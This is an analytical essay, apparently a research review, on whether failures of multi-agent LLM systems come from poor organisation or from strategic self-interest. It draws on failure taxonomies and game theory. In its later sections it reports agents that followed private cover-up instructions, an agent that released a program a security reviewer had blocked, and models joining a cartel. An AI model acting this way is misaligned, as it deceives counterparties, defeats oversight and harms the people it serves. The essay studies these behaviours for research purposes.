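# Whether observed failures of multi-agent LLM systems are strategic or mundane

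## What counts as a strategic failure and what counts as a mundane one

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), work on one task and exchange messages. Companies use these systems to write programs, search for information and prove theorems. The systems often fail, and people who study the failures disagree about whether they are mundane or strategic. Some look mundane, like the failures of a badly run office where instructions are vague, messages get lost and nobody checks the work. Others might be strategic, as in an arms race, where each party acts sensibly in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. Clearer instructions and better checks help with mundane failures but do little for strategic ones, where the remedy is to change what each agent stands to gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose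 results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for working out such a change.

A mundane failure comes from unclear instructions, lost information, missing checks or lack of skill, and it would occur even if every agent had the same objective. A strategic failure occurs because an agent pursues an objective of its own while taking into account what other agents will do, and the failure changes when the agent's rewards change. These definitions are hard to apply to a real log.

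### A software team made of agents

Suppose a medical clinic orders a booking program, and the supplier gives the job to a team of LLM agents. An LLM agent is a language model with instructions, a memory of its conversation and tools for actions such as opening files or running code. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) defines an agent by much the same parts. The supplier uses a multi-agent framework, which is software that divides a task among agents and carries their messages. The framework sets up four agents, each with a role written into its instructions. An orchestrator divides and assigns the work, an analyst reads the clinic's documents and lists what the program must do, a programmer writes the code, and a tester runs it. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks the paper examines, imitate a software firm in this way.

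The framework also keeps an execution trace, the full log of what the agents in one run wrote and did. Most of what researchers know about failures comes from reading traces. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. All four agents here have the same principal, the supplier. If the clinic sent its own agent to negotiate the price, there would be two principals with partly opposed interests.

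Fixed roles are becoming less common. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool that lets a lead agent delegate to teammates working in parallel. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes a larger case. Anthropic asked one lead agent and 999 helpers to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but did not tell them how to organise the work. Within ten minutes the lead agent had set up five tables in a shared database, for assigning jobs, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. The tables kept the helpers from duplicating work, and the team finished in 28.7 hours. A lead agent may therefore now design the organisation as well as run it, and a mistake in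 that design would be a mundane failure on a large scale.

### Payoffs, best responses and defection

A situation is strategic when the other side may react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the slope determine how the rock moves, but the person may see the kick coming and may kick back.

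In game theory, a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. On a common reading, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, an agent's payoffs summarise what its behaviour consistently tends to bring about. They need not stand for feelings, and the same mathematics applies to a person, a bee or a firm. Researchers can therefore ask whether a language model's behaviour follows a payoff without first settling whether the model really wants anything.

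An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given the others' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every agent is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing its own action alone. With two agents, let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the first agent's payoff when it does *a* and the other does *b*. The first agent is playing a best response if *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*) for every alternative *a*′, and the pair is an equilibrium if the matching condition also holds for the second agent. An encyclopedia.com entry, also titled *Game Theory*, adds the corollary that if an outcome is not an equilibrium, some player chose badly or misread the situation, so payoffs alone can't explain the outcome.

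The best-known game shows how an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose the clinic has hired two rival suppliers, one for booking and one for billing, and each has sent an agent whose payoff is its own supplier's gain. Each agent has a fact that the other needs. Passing it on lowers the sender's payoff by 1, because it takes time from the sender's own work, and raises the receiver's payoff by 3. The table lists the booking agent's payoff first.

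| | Billing agent shares | Billing agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Booking agent shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Booking agent withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the billing agent shares, the booking agent gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If the billing agent withholds, the booking agent loses 1 by sharing and gets 0 by withholding. Withholding is better either way, and the same is true for the billing agent, so both withhold and get 0 when they could each have had 2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs: the temptation to be the only one who withholds (3 here), the reward for mutual cooperation (2), the punishment for mutual refusal (0) and the payoff of the lone cooperator (−1). Withholding is defection in this game because it raises an agent's own payoff at the group's expense.

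If one supplier instead employs both agents, and each agent's payoff is their combined gain, mutual sharing is worth 4 to each agent, one-sided sharing 2 and mutual withholding 0. Each agent then does best by sharing, whatever the other does. The prediction is reversed because the payoffs have changed, while the agents' skills, memories and message channel are the same as before.

The first version is a mixed-motive game because the agents' payoffs partly agree (both prefer mutual sharing to mutual withholding) and partly conflict. The second is a common-interest game, in which every agent receives the same payoff from each outcome. Some common-interest games are harder than this one. If two programmers must each choose a date format, and the code works only when the formats match, both choosing day-first and both choosing month-first are equally good equilibria. Neither programmer can work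 out which format to pick from their shared goal alone.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together. Hammond and colleagues define "the same" strictly. Two agents that win or lose a prize as a team have the same goal, but two agents competing for a prize that only one can win have opposed interests, even though both want it. The programmers with clashing date formats are an example of miscoordination.

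Conflict is the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues count any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could be changed to make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual withholding in the table qualifies, even though the agents aren't fighting. One of their examples is an AI assistant that makes a reservation at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each user gains a little from having such an assistant, but if everyone has one, the restaurants can't plan.

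Collusion is cooperation where it is not supposed to happen. Markets are the standard case, since buyers rely on sellers to compete. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms spread from 2017. In places with only two competing stations, margins rose by 28% after adoption, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Collusion can also arise among agents whose interests agree, if they do something together that their principals would have forbidden.

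Conflict requires divergent goals, and collusion requires unwanted cooperation. Miscoordination requires neither, so it can be common even in a team with one principal and one goal. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from agents competently pursuing any goal. One example is a programmer agent that cannot program. "Mundane failure" as defined above includes these cases and much miscoordination, though how much miscoordination it should include is disputed.

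### One missing message

In the earlier example of four agents building a clinic's booking program, the analyst reads in the clinic's documents that its records system stores dates with the day first. The analyst sends the programmer the opening hours, the doctors' names and the length of an appointment, but leaves out the date format. The programmer writes code that puts the month first. The tester tries a booking for 4 April, which reads the same either way, and passes the program, so patients turn up on the wrong days.

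A may have lost the fact, because the document came early in a long conversation and the framework had since trimmed A's memory. A may also have lacked the information that B needed the fact, because the orchestrator never mentioned that B's code would write dates. Or A may have withheld the fact. If A's instructions promise it credit for every defect it reports, for example, A does better if B makes the mistake and A finds it next week.

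In all three stories, A has the same instructions, opens the same document and sends the same message, and B writes the same faulty code, so the traces look the same. A trace might include A's private reasoning, which could help tell the stories apart. But Yadav, Black and Sourbut, who read thousands of examples of such reasoning in an experiment on sharing information, caution in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) that a model's reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of determining it.

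The same problem arises in a real trace from Cemri and colleagues, in which a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read documentation that called for a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the logins failed. Cemri and colleagues label this "information withholding", which they define as a failure to pass on important information, with no reference to motive. They also point out that missing information can have different root causes. A reader who takes "withholding" in its everyday sense will infer intent, although the researchers coded only that the information was not passed on.

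Language models also have trouble judging why a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, includes a trial in which several models did this with the same inputs and the same definitions of failure, and they still disagreed on the finer questions of cause. They saw only each run's final answer and the correct answer, so judges with whole traces might agree more often, though a whole trace would not help them in the clinic's case.

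The three explanations differ in what would have happened under other conditions, and an experimenter can test this by changing one thing and running the team again. The table gives the simplest expected result for each explanation.

| Why A did not send the fact | Remove A's credit for defects | Restore the document to A's memory | Tell A that B's code writes dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forgot it | No change | A sends it | No change |
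| A did not know B needed it | No change | No change | A sends it |
| A held it back for advantage | A sends it | No change | No change |

As a working test, then, a failure is strategic if changing only the payoffs would change the behaviour, and mundane if changing only the instructions, the memory or the checks would. Part of this method already exists in earlier work described in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), a paper on diagnosing multi-agent failures. That work trained a fault-finding model on runs labelled through counterfactual replay (running the trace again with a step altered) and fault injection (putting a known error into a run and observing the result). It was designed to identify the agent and the step responsible, so testing for motive would mean altering the payoffs too.

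The test takes some care to apply to language models, because an LLM agent usually learns its payoffs by reading them. The promise of credit for defects is a sentence in A's instructions, and if A had merely overlooked B's needs, a new sentence about a "bonus" might prompt it to send facts just by drawing its attention to sharing. A cleaner experiment keeps the wording the same and changes only the size of the reward. Even then, an agent may have picked up a habit of bargaining from the rewards in its training, and a different number in its instructions might not change that habit. A lack of response to payoffs is therefore weaker evidence that a failure is mundane than a response is that it is strategic.

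### When a failure passes both tests

The answer to both questions can be yes for the same failure. Yadav and colleagues found this with two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5-mini. They put ten copies of a model in a simulated organisation, gave each copy information that others needed, and told all of them to maximise the group's revenue. A copy neither lost nor earned anything by sharing. In one variant, the researchers kept the payoffs the same and added a short protocol telling each copy to request what it needed, send what others requested, and submit finished work at once. The group completed 83% more tasks with o3 and 99% more with GPT-5-mini. In another variant, they left out the protocol and paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The group completed 191% more tasks with o3 and 75% more with GPT-5-mini.

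The payoffs of the clinic's two suppliers help explain how both changes could work. If sharing costs nothing, an agent that cares only about its own payoff gets the same whether it shares or withholds. All four cells of the table are then equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own choice, and the theory does not predict which one the agents will reach. Yadav and colleagues contrast this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection strictly raises the defector's own payoff. Because the sender neither gains nor loses by sharing, a small bonus or a direct instruction can be enough to change what it does. There is little reason to insist that such a failure is either strategic or mundane. It is more useful to measure how much of the lost performance each change recovers. By that measure, o3 responded more to payoffs and GPT-5-mini more to instructions.

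### Three positions and four disputes

Studies of execution traces, above all the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) of Cemri and colleagues, attribute most failures to poor specifications, confused roles, lost context and weak checking, and report almost no defection. There are three main ways to read that result. The first is that the failures are engineering faults, and game theory offers little help in fixing them. The second is that the systems studied could not have shown strategic failure, because every agent worked for the same principal towards the same goal. The third is that the failures still fall within game theory, because it includes common-interest games, which agents can play badly without ever defecting.

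These positions differ on four points. The first is whether an agent that does not help is unable to help or disposed not to. The second is whether agents with opposed interests do what their payoffs predict or something less orderly. The third is how agents behave in recent systems, which differ considerably from the teams in the older traces. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together, and that in July 2026 hundreds of its agents organised themselves into teams, unprompted, during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The fourth is how better models will affect these failures. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect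 the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want and more capable agents may make things worse.

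## The case that the failures are mundane: what 1,642 execution traces showed

The view that multi-agent failures are engineering faults rests mainly on the traces that Cemri and colleagues collected at Berkeley to build MAST. Teams of LLM agents often scored barely higher than single agents on popular benchmarks, and the frameworks in the group's sample failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Engineers can't tell from a failure rate what to repair, so the group read the logs.

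### How the traces became fourteen failure modes

The sample covers seven frameworks: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Their agents wrote small programs, fixed bugs in existing software, solved math problems and answered questions that required web searches. They ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama.

Six experts read the first 150 traces without a preset list of failures. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which a reader writes a short description beside each notable event, compares the descriptions across documents, merges those that describe the same thing, and stops when further documents add nothing new. Unlike a checklist of software faults, this method let the experts record one agent sabotaging another if they saw it, so the absence of any such entry from the final list is some evidence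 that nobody did.

Three annotators then labelled the same small set of traces separately, discussed where they differed, rewrote the definitions and tried again on new traces. They reached an agreement of 0.88, measured by Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement would be a poor guide here, because most modes are absent from most traces, and two readers who marked a mode at random would still agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which two readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

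κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people read 100 traces and each marks a certain mode in 10 of them. If they mark at random, they will agree on about 82 traces, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If nine of their ten marks fall on the same traces, they agree on 98, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.89. The three annotators were roughly that close. (Kappa compares two readers at a time, so a figure for three is an average over pairs.)

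Reading all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken far too long, so a language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled them using the definitions and some worked examples. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.77. If ten of 100 traces contained a failure, a second reader who found eight of them and wrongly added two others would have about the same kappa. This is good enough to rank the common modes, but a handful of wrong labels can change a rare mode's share a lot.

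Kappa also measures only whether readers use a label in the same way. In a later paper, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, several of the same researchers write that their agreement test shows that people or models can apply a code consistently, but that they need separate evidence to tell whether the code is correct (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026).

### What the labels were

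The table lists the published failure modes and each mode's share of all labels. System design issues account for 44.2%, inter-agent misalignment for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%.

| Category | Mode | What happens in the trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished steps for no reason | 15.7% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on after they should have stopped | 12.4% |
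| System design | Disobey task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent reverts to an earlier state of the discussion | 2.8% |
| System design | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons towards one action and takes another | 13.2% |
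| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The work drifts from its objective | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent guesses where it should have asked | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without cause | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what a colleague sent | 1.9% |
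| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something important | 0.85% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check approves faulty work | 9.1% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the work, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Agents stop before the work is complete | 6.2% |

Many of these failures also happen in badly run offices. In a typical case, ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but did not enforce the rules of chess. The reviewer had checked only whether the code ran, and no other agent had tested the rules.

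The two failure modes that most resemble defection, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, account for 0.85% and 1.90% of labels, or 2.75% together. One trace can carry several labels. In a later set of traces, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found an average of 2.6 to 5.3 failure modes per trace, depending on the model. If the original traces carried about four each, withholding would appear in roughly one trace in thirty.

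The share of failures that look suspicious depends on which failure modes one counts. An agent that does not ask for clarification might prefer not to know the answer, and an agent that leaves its role might be taking over a better one. Adding those two modes brings the total to 11.05%. Adding reasoning–action mismatch as well, on the ground that a deceiver plans one thing and does another, brings it to 24.25%. That seems to me too broad for most cases, since a model that loses track of what it was doing produces the same mismatch. Still, the "under 3%" figure only counts failures by the names of their modes, so the case for the mundane reading also requires looking at what happened in the traces.

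In the best-known of those events, a phone agent never told its supervisor the right username format. The supervisor never asked why the logins were failing, so the episode is also an example of failing to ask for clarification. It is hard to see what either agent could have gained by withholding the format or not asking about it, since both belonged to one system with one task, and the whole system failed when the logins did.

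### Failures that a lone agent can commit

Counting the failure modes by whether they need a second party gives more support to the mundane reading. Only four of the fourteen clearly need one: conversation reset, failure to ask for clarification, ignored input and withheld information. These make up 11.75% of the labels. An agent working alone could fail in the other ten ways, which make up about 88% of the labels and include the largest mode in the category called inter-agent misalignment. If lone agents also fail in these ways, strategy towards other agents isn't necessary to explain the failures.

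Single agents also fail in these ways. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of agents handling faults in computer systems. The agents ran on the newer models Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. A companion paper, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), used MAST on single agents that alternate between reasoning and calling a tool. Step repetition was the most common failure mode, as in the Berkeley sample.

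Jha and colleagues also tested ways to fix the failures they had labelled. When a fault spreads through a computer system, the service that raises the alarm is often not the one that caused it, so the agent has to trace the links back. In many failed runs, the agent never looked at the faulty component or never fetched the evidence about it. It seldom ignored evidence it had. The researchers then had the agent follow paths from the symptoms to the causes, without giving it any new information. The rate at which a model was right in most of its attempts rose by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. They also built a system in which ordinary software chooses what to examine next and keeps the records, while the model judges one component at a time. On a combined measure of accuracy and consistency, it scored on average seven times as high as the original agents.

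Performance rose after the researchers changed the order of the evidence and the bookkeeping without changing anyone's payoff, which is very clear evidence of a mundane failure. But it isn't direct evidence about the failure modes that require a second agent, which are the ones in dispute.

### "Misalignment" without conflicting goals

The name of the second category has caused confusion because "misalignment" in AI safety usually means that a system's goals differ from what people want. In MAST, it means that agents fail to coordinate their information and actions. An agent that guesses at the meaning of an unclear request, or accidentally restarts a conversation, counts as misaligned even if it has the same goals as the other agents.

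VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco's subsidiary Outshift, says the Berkeley researchers could attribute roughly a third of failures to "misaligned goals". That fraction matches the 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment, but the article takes "misalignment" to be about goals, and none of that category's six modes records what an agent's goal was. Outshift has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since the article goes on to present its tools for getting agents to agree on intent.

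The article's own examples support the mundane reading. In one, a sales agent reports that a customer needs a feature to support 100,000 users. The engineering agents build for 100,000 users in total, but the customer meant 100,000 at once. Vijoy Pandey, who runs Outshift, treats this as a failure of goal alignment, but everyone in the example wants to satisfy the customer and the requirement is ambiguous. In Outshift's staged debates among teams of five agents, 75% ended with every agent agreeing on a wrong outcome because agents gave up their positions too easily. Agents with sharply opposed interests would probably give up less easily. Pandey also describes sales, legal and finance agents that each pursue their own department's measure of success. That would be a real conflict of incentives, and it may well occur in companies, but it is a separate claim that MAST's figure can't support.

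The misreading also appears in the research literature. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "conflicting objectives" under MAST's second category, which has no such mode. They also describe the failure rates of 41% to 87% as "in production", although the Berkeley agents were working on benchmarks. They report that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations", but the published shares for the first two categories add up to 76.5%. More importantly, MAST has no mode for a model that can't do the task, so its percentages can't show that lack of skill was rare.

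An earlier draft of the taxonomy may have encouraged the confusion. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* (Pan et al., 2025), a workshop paper, presented 18 failure modes in four categories, based on five systems and the work of four expert annotators. One category was "inter-agent conflict and coordination gaps". Another was "specification ambiguities and misalignment", which grouped misalignment with unclear instructions. The published version dropped the word "conflict" and moved "misalignment" to the category about communication. The labels changed a good deal in a few months, as is normal while a taxonomy is being developed, so a category's name is a poor basis for a theory.

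### Repairs that keep the model fixed

If a team fails because of its organisation, reorganising it should help even when the model stays the same. Cemri and colleagues tried this with two frameworks. In one version of ChatDev, they rewrote the role instructions so that junior agents would stop closing discussions that their superiors should close. In another, they replaced the one-way sequence of stages with a loop that sends work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirms that it has passed every review. In one version of AG2, they rewrote the instructions to require a check of the answer, and in another they split the job among a solver, a programmer and a verifier.

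| Framework and task | Original | Better instructions | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

People usually cite the rise in ChatDev's first row, but that test had only 32 programs, and ChatDev went from 8 successes to 13. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. AG2 gained fewer percentage points, but it had less room to improve. Better instructions removed about a third of its failures with GPT-4, while the new workflow removed about a fifth of ChatDev's failures on the small programs. With GPT-4, the extra agents in AG2's new workflow brought almost no improvement.

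Cemri and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing these systems to human organisations. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents, they argue that a group of capable people can still fail disastrously if it is badly structured. They also cite studies of high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. These organisations keep ranks and duties distinct, and also defer to whoever knows most about the problem at hand. A ChatDev agent that takes decisions reserved for its superior violates the first principle, and an agent that guesses when a colleague has the answer violates the second. On this account, better models will help, but even an organisation of excellent members needs clear roles, good communication channels and checks at more than one level.

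The comparison is persuasive but incomplete. It leaves out organisational research on members who pursue budgets or careers of their own, though the researchers had little reason to include it, since every agent in the Berkeley sample worked for the same principal. They go beyond what an ordinary engineer might say by arguing that standard message formats will not cure many of the communication failures, because an agent also has to work out what its colleagues need to know. The clinic's analyst could have used a perfect message form and still left out the date format.

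Later work suggests that the MAST taxonomy is useful for repairing failures whatever their deeper causes. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues gave SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software, different kinds of feedback while it worked on a small set of real bugs. It solved 60% when it criticised its own attempts in free text, 68% when it checked its work against MAST, and 70% when it used a list of failures drawn from its own earlier traces. Adding a list of this last kind to Anthropic's Claude Code as a skill raised its success rate from 64.0% to 70.7%. These gains came without retraining the models or changing their rewards. Telling an agent which mistakes it tends to make was enough to prevent some of them, as one would expect if the failures were mundane.

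### From symptoms to causes

A label describes a symptom rather than its cause, so the fact that most labels are mundane is limited evidence that most failures are. "Information withholding" would fit all three stories about the clinic's analyst, and the failure modes that sound innocent are no clearer about causes. An agent could stop early because it misread the stopping rule, or because its instructions rewarded it for finishing fast. The annotators had good practical reasons to record only what they could see, but as a result their count of defections includes only visible ones.

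Finding even the immediate cause of a failure is difficult. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test in which a language model has to name the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a decisive error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Models have improved since then and would presumably score higher now. But the test covers only who made the mistake, and determining motive requires evidence that may not be in the log.

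A mode can also occur without doing harm, and several of the fourteen are about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. Step repetition, the most common mode, is a likely example of a harmless one, since someone diagnosing a computer fault has good reason to run the same query twice. Incorrect verification, by contrast, appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones in the Gemini 3 Flash traces that Jha and colleagues labelled. That doesn't prove that bad checking caused the failures, since a wrong answer gives a checker more opportunity to be wrong, but it is much better evidence than frequency alone. MAST's shares show how often each mode occurs, but an engineer would rather know how many failures eliminating it would prevent.

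The list of failures also depends on which systems are studied. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues had software draw up separate lists for six domains and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 items would score if they had five in common. One failure that a general list misses is a programming agent that picks the option that looks best at each step when the problem requires comparing whole sequences of choices. Another is a science agent whose arithmetic is consistent but whose answer violates a physical law. These are failures of skill, so in this respect a fixed list undercounts mundane failures. The low overlap also means that the 2.75% may not hold for systems unlike the original seven.

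After the new workflow, ChatDev still failed on 19 of its 32 programs, and Cemri and colleagues conclude that the failures they identified need more sophisticated solutions. The remaining failures could come from weak models, from organisational faults that nobody has fixed yet, or from something else. Giving the whole task to a single agent and comparing the scores would separate out lack of skill, and changing what each agent stands to gain would test for strategy. The repairs included neither test. They show that better organisation prevents some failures, which is useful, but a test that changes only instructions and workflow can't show how much changing the payoffs would also help. Yadav and colleagues got large improvements from both kinds of change in the same simulated company.

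### Other teams, other traces

Researchers working independently of MAST have arrived at similar lists of failures. *Magentic-One* (2024), which introduced a team of agents for general computer tasks, includes an automated analysis of the team's logs. Its codes include "persistent-inefficient-actions" and "insufficient-verification-steps". In one example, the web-browsing agent kept repeating failing searches without changing the query. In another, agents skipped the checks on a dataset and carried the errors into the later analysis. These codes correspond closely to step repetition and incomplete verification in MAST, which came later.

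In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on the failures of LLM agents, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) group more than sixty named types of error into six clusters. They regard agreement between separate research teams as better evidence than the consistency of any one team. They also point out that researchers on multi-agent systems had identified poor communication protocols and coordination overhead as central problems long before language models. LLM agents differ from those earlier systems in that they receive their roles in ordinary prose and negotiate their protocols as they go. The agreement is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because only two of the 27 deal mainly with coordination among agents, and MAST is one of the taxonomies the review draws on.

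*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) provides a much tougher test. It reports on more than 2,500 runs of agents that acted for different principals, in 488 scenarios ranging from legal drafting to auctions and contract negotiations. The agents used recent models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6). Each agent had its own documents, passwords and tools in a separate container, and could reach the others only by message. Some principals wanted the same result, while others had partly or wholly opposed interests. If MAST found few strategic failures only because its setting was cooperative, there should have been many in these runs.

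Many of the failures were mundane. Lead agents had a directory of colleagues, but often contacted nobody unless the task mentioned which documents a colleague held. One lead agent, working on an antitrust case, listed an expert report and a file of sales data as "not provided" when two other agents had them and it had asked neither. In another scenario, an agent with web access told a colleague that it couldn't look up the winner of the 2026 World Cup. Its built-in browsing tool had failed, and it never tried a simple command that worked for another agent in the same position. The colleague couldn't have distinguished this from a refusal to help, but the record of what happened inside the container shows that the agent didn't know what it could do.

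The researchers also found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, and made proper checks when the procedure required them. In one software release, the rules required a test of the file that one agent had supplied to another. The file failed in the first round and passed in the third and fourth. When no check was required, agents trusted what they were told, even if the speaker's principal had an interest in deceiving them.

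Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 failure modes, 13 of which have an equivalent in MAST, although often in a sharper form. Of the other seven, only collusion is strategic on its face. The rest include failing to notice one's own abilities, declaring a document missing without asking for it, and acting on an expired approval. Withholding information is a failure mode in MAST, but it can be part of the job for an agent negotiating against another, and the characteristic failure there was disclosing too much. In a lease negotiation, the seller's agent only had to confirm the agreed terms, but it also revealed that its principal would have accepted $350,000, which its instructions had told it not to disclose. This wasn't defection, because the agent gained nothing and damaged its own side.

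Some other conduct was less innocent. In several scenarios the researchers privately instructed one agent to cover something up, and the agent's filings usually followed that instruction, even after contrary evidence had arrived. One agent withheld a program's component list from a security reviewer and released the program even though the reviewer had blocked it. Some models also joined a buyers' cartel when their instructions encouraged it, but none did without that encouragement. So agents in this study carried out strategies against others when given them, but the researchers did not find them inventing a cartel on their own.

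The comparison with MAST has limits. Shekkizhar and colleagues used agents to tag most of the traces and confirmed the consequential findings by hand. They make claims about which failures occur, not how often, so we can't tell whether the strategic share rose above 2.75%. A high score can also hide a failure. One legal memorandum earned 0.91 out of 1 even though the agent that wrote it had reported a set of excerpts as "not provided" when the only other agent had them. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that an outsider can't tell such a false report from deliberate deception without inspecting the logs of each agent's environment, which in real dealings between companies would belong to someone else.

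They propose remedies for both mundane and strategic failures. For missed contacts and lost information, they recommend ordinary engineering, namely better directories and messages with set fields for an agent's abilities, the origin of a claim and the limits on disclosure. For agents with diverging interests, they recommend mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how to choose rules under which self-interested behaviour leads to acceptable results. In one of their sealed-bid auctions, buyers told to deceive gained nothing by it because the rules awarded the item to the highest authorised bid.

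## The case that the studied systems could not have shown strategic failure

The best reply to the mundane reading draws on cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems can help people and other agents solve problems of cooperation. The agents in the Berkeley traces had nothing to gain by defecting, so the traces would contain almost no defection even if language models defected whenever it benefited them. We therefore can't tell from these traces how models would behave if they had something to gain by defecting.

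### Conflict between faithful agents

Hammond and colleagues published the main argument in February 2025, a month before MAST appeared, so they were not responding to it. They start from a gap in AI safety research, which has mostly dealt with a single AI system serving a single person. In that setting, the central problem is to align the system with the person's wishes. Even if engineers solved that problem completely, agents serving people with diverging interests could still come into conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect well-aligned agents to compete and cooperate much as people do now.

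In the game between the clinic's two rival suppliers, making careless agents perfectly faithful would leave both suppliers slightly worse off. Two perfectly faithful agents both withhold their facts and get 0. If each agent instead shares its fact by mistake in one run out of ten, it loses 1 in the tenth of runs where it shares and gains 3 in the tenth where the other agent shares, for an average of 0.2.

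Hammond and colleagues go further and cite theoretical work in which capable, aligned agents with almost identical objectives still produce disastrous outcomes. The reply to the mundane reading relies only on the weaker claim that conflict requires some divergence of interests, and on which systems existed at the time. When Hammond and colleagues wrote, multi-agent deployments were rare and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses, and AI systems did not yet have many mixed-motive interactions.

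A developer can give ten agents the same goal by copying one sentence into each agent's instructions, so researchers who collect agent teams will mostly collect teams whose members share a goal. People seldom agree so completely, and even two players on one sports team may each want to score the winning point. Hammond and colleagues think that common-interest games will most often arise when a single principal deploys several agents on one task. They regard nearly all strategic interactions in the wider world as mixed-motive. On that view, the Berkeley sample consisted of the kind of system in which defection is hardest to find.

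### What the seven frameworks had in common

Every team in the sample had one principal and one task. In ChatDev, the programmer and the reviewer both work for whoever asked for the program, and neither has a client of its own or a budget to protect.

The scoring also kept any agent from coming out ahead while the team did badly. Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure when the team missed the objective of its task, and they gave no agent a separate score. This hides some strategic behaviour, because a run would count as a success if one agent took advantage of another but the program still worked.

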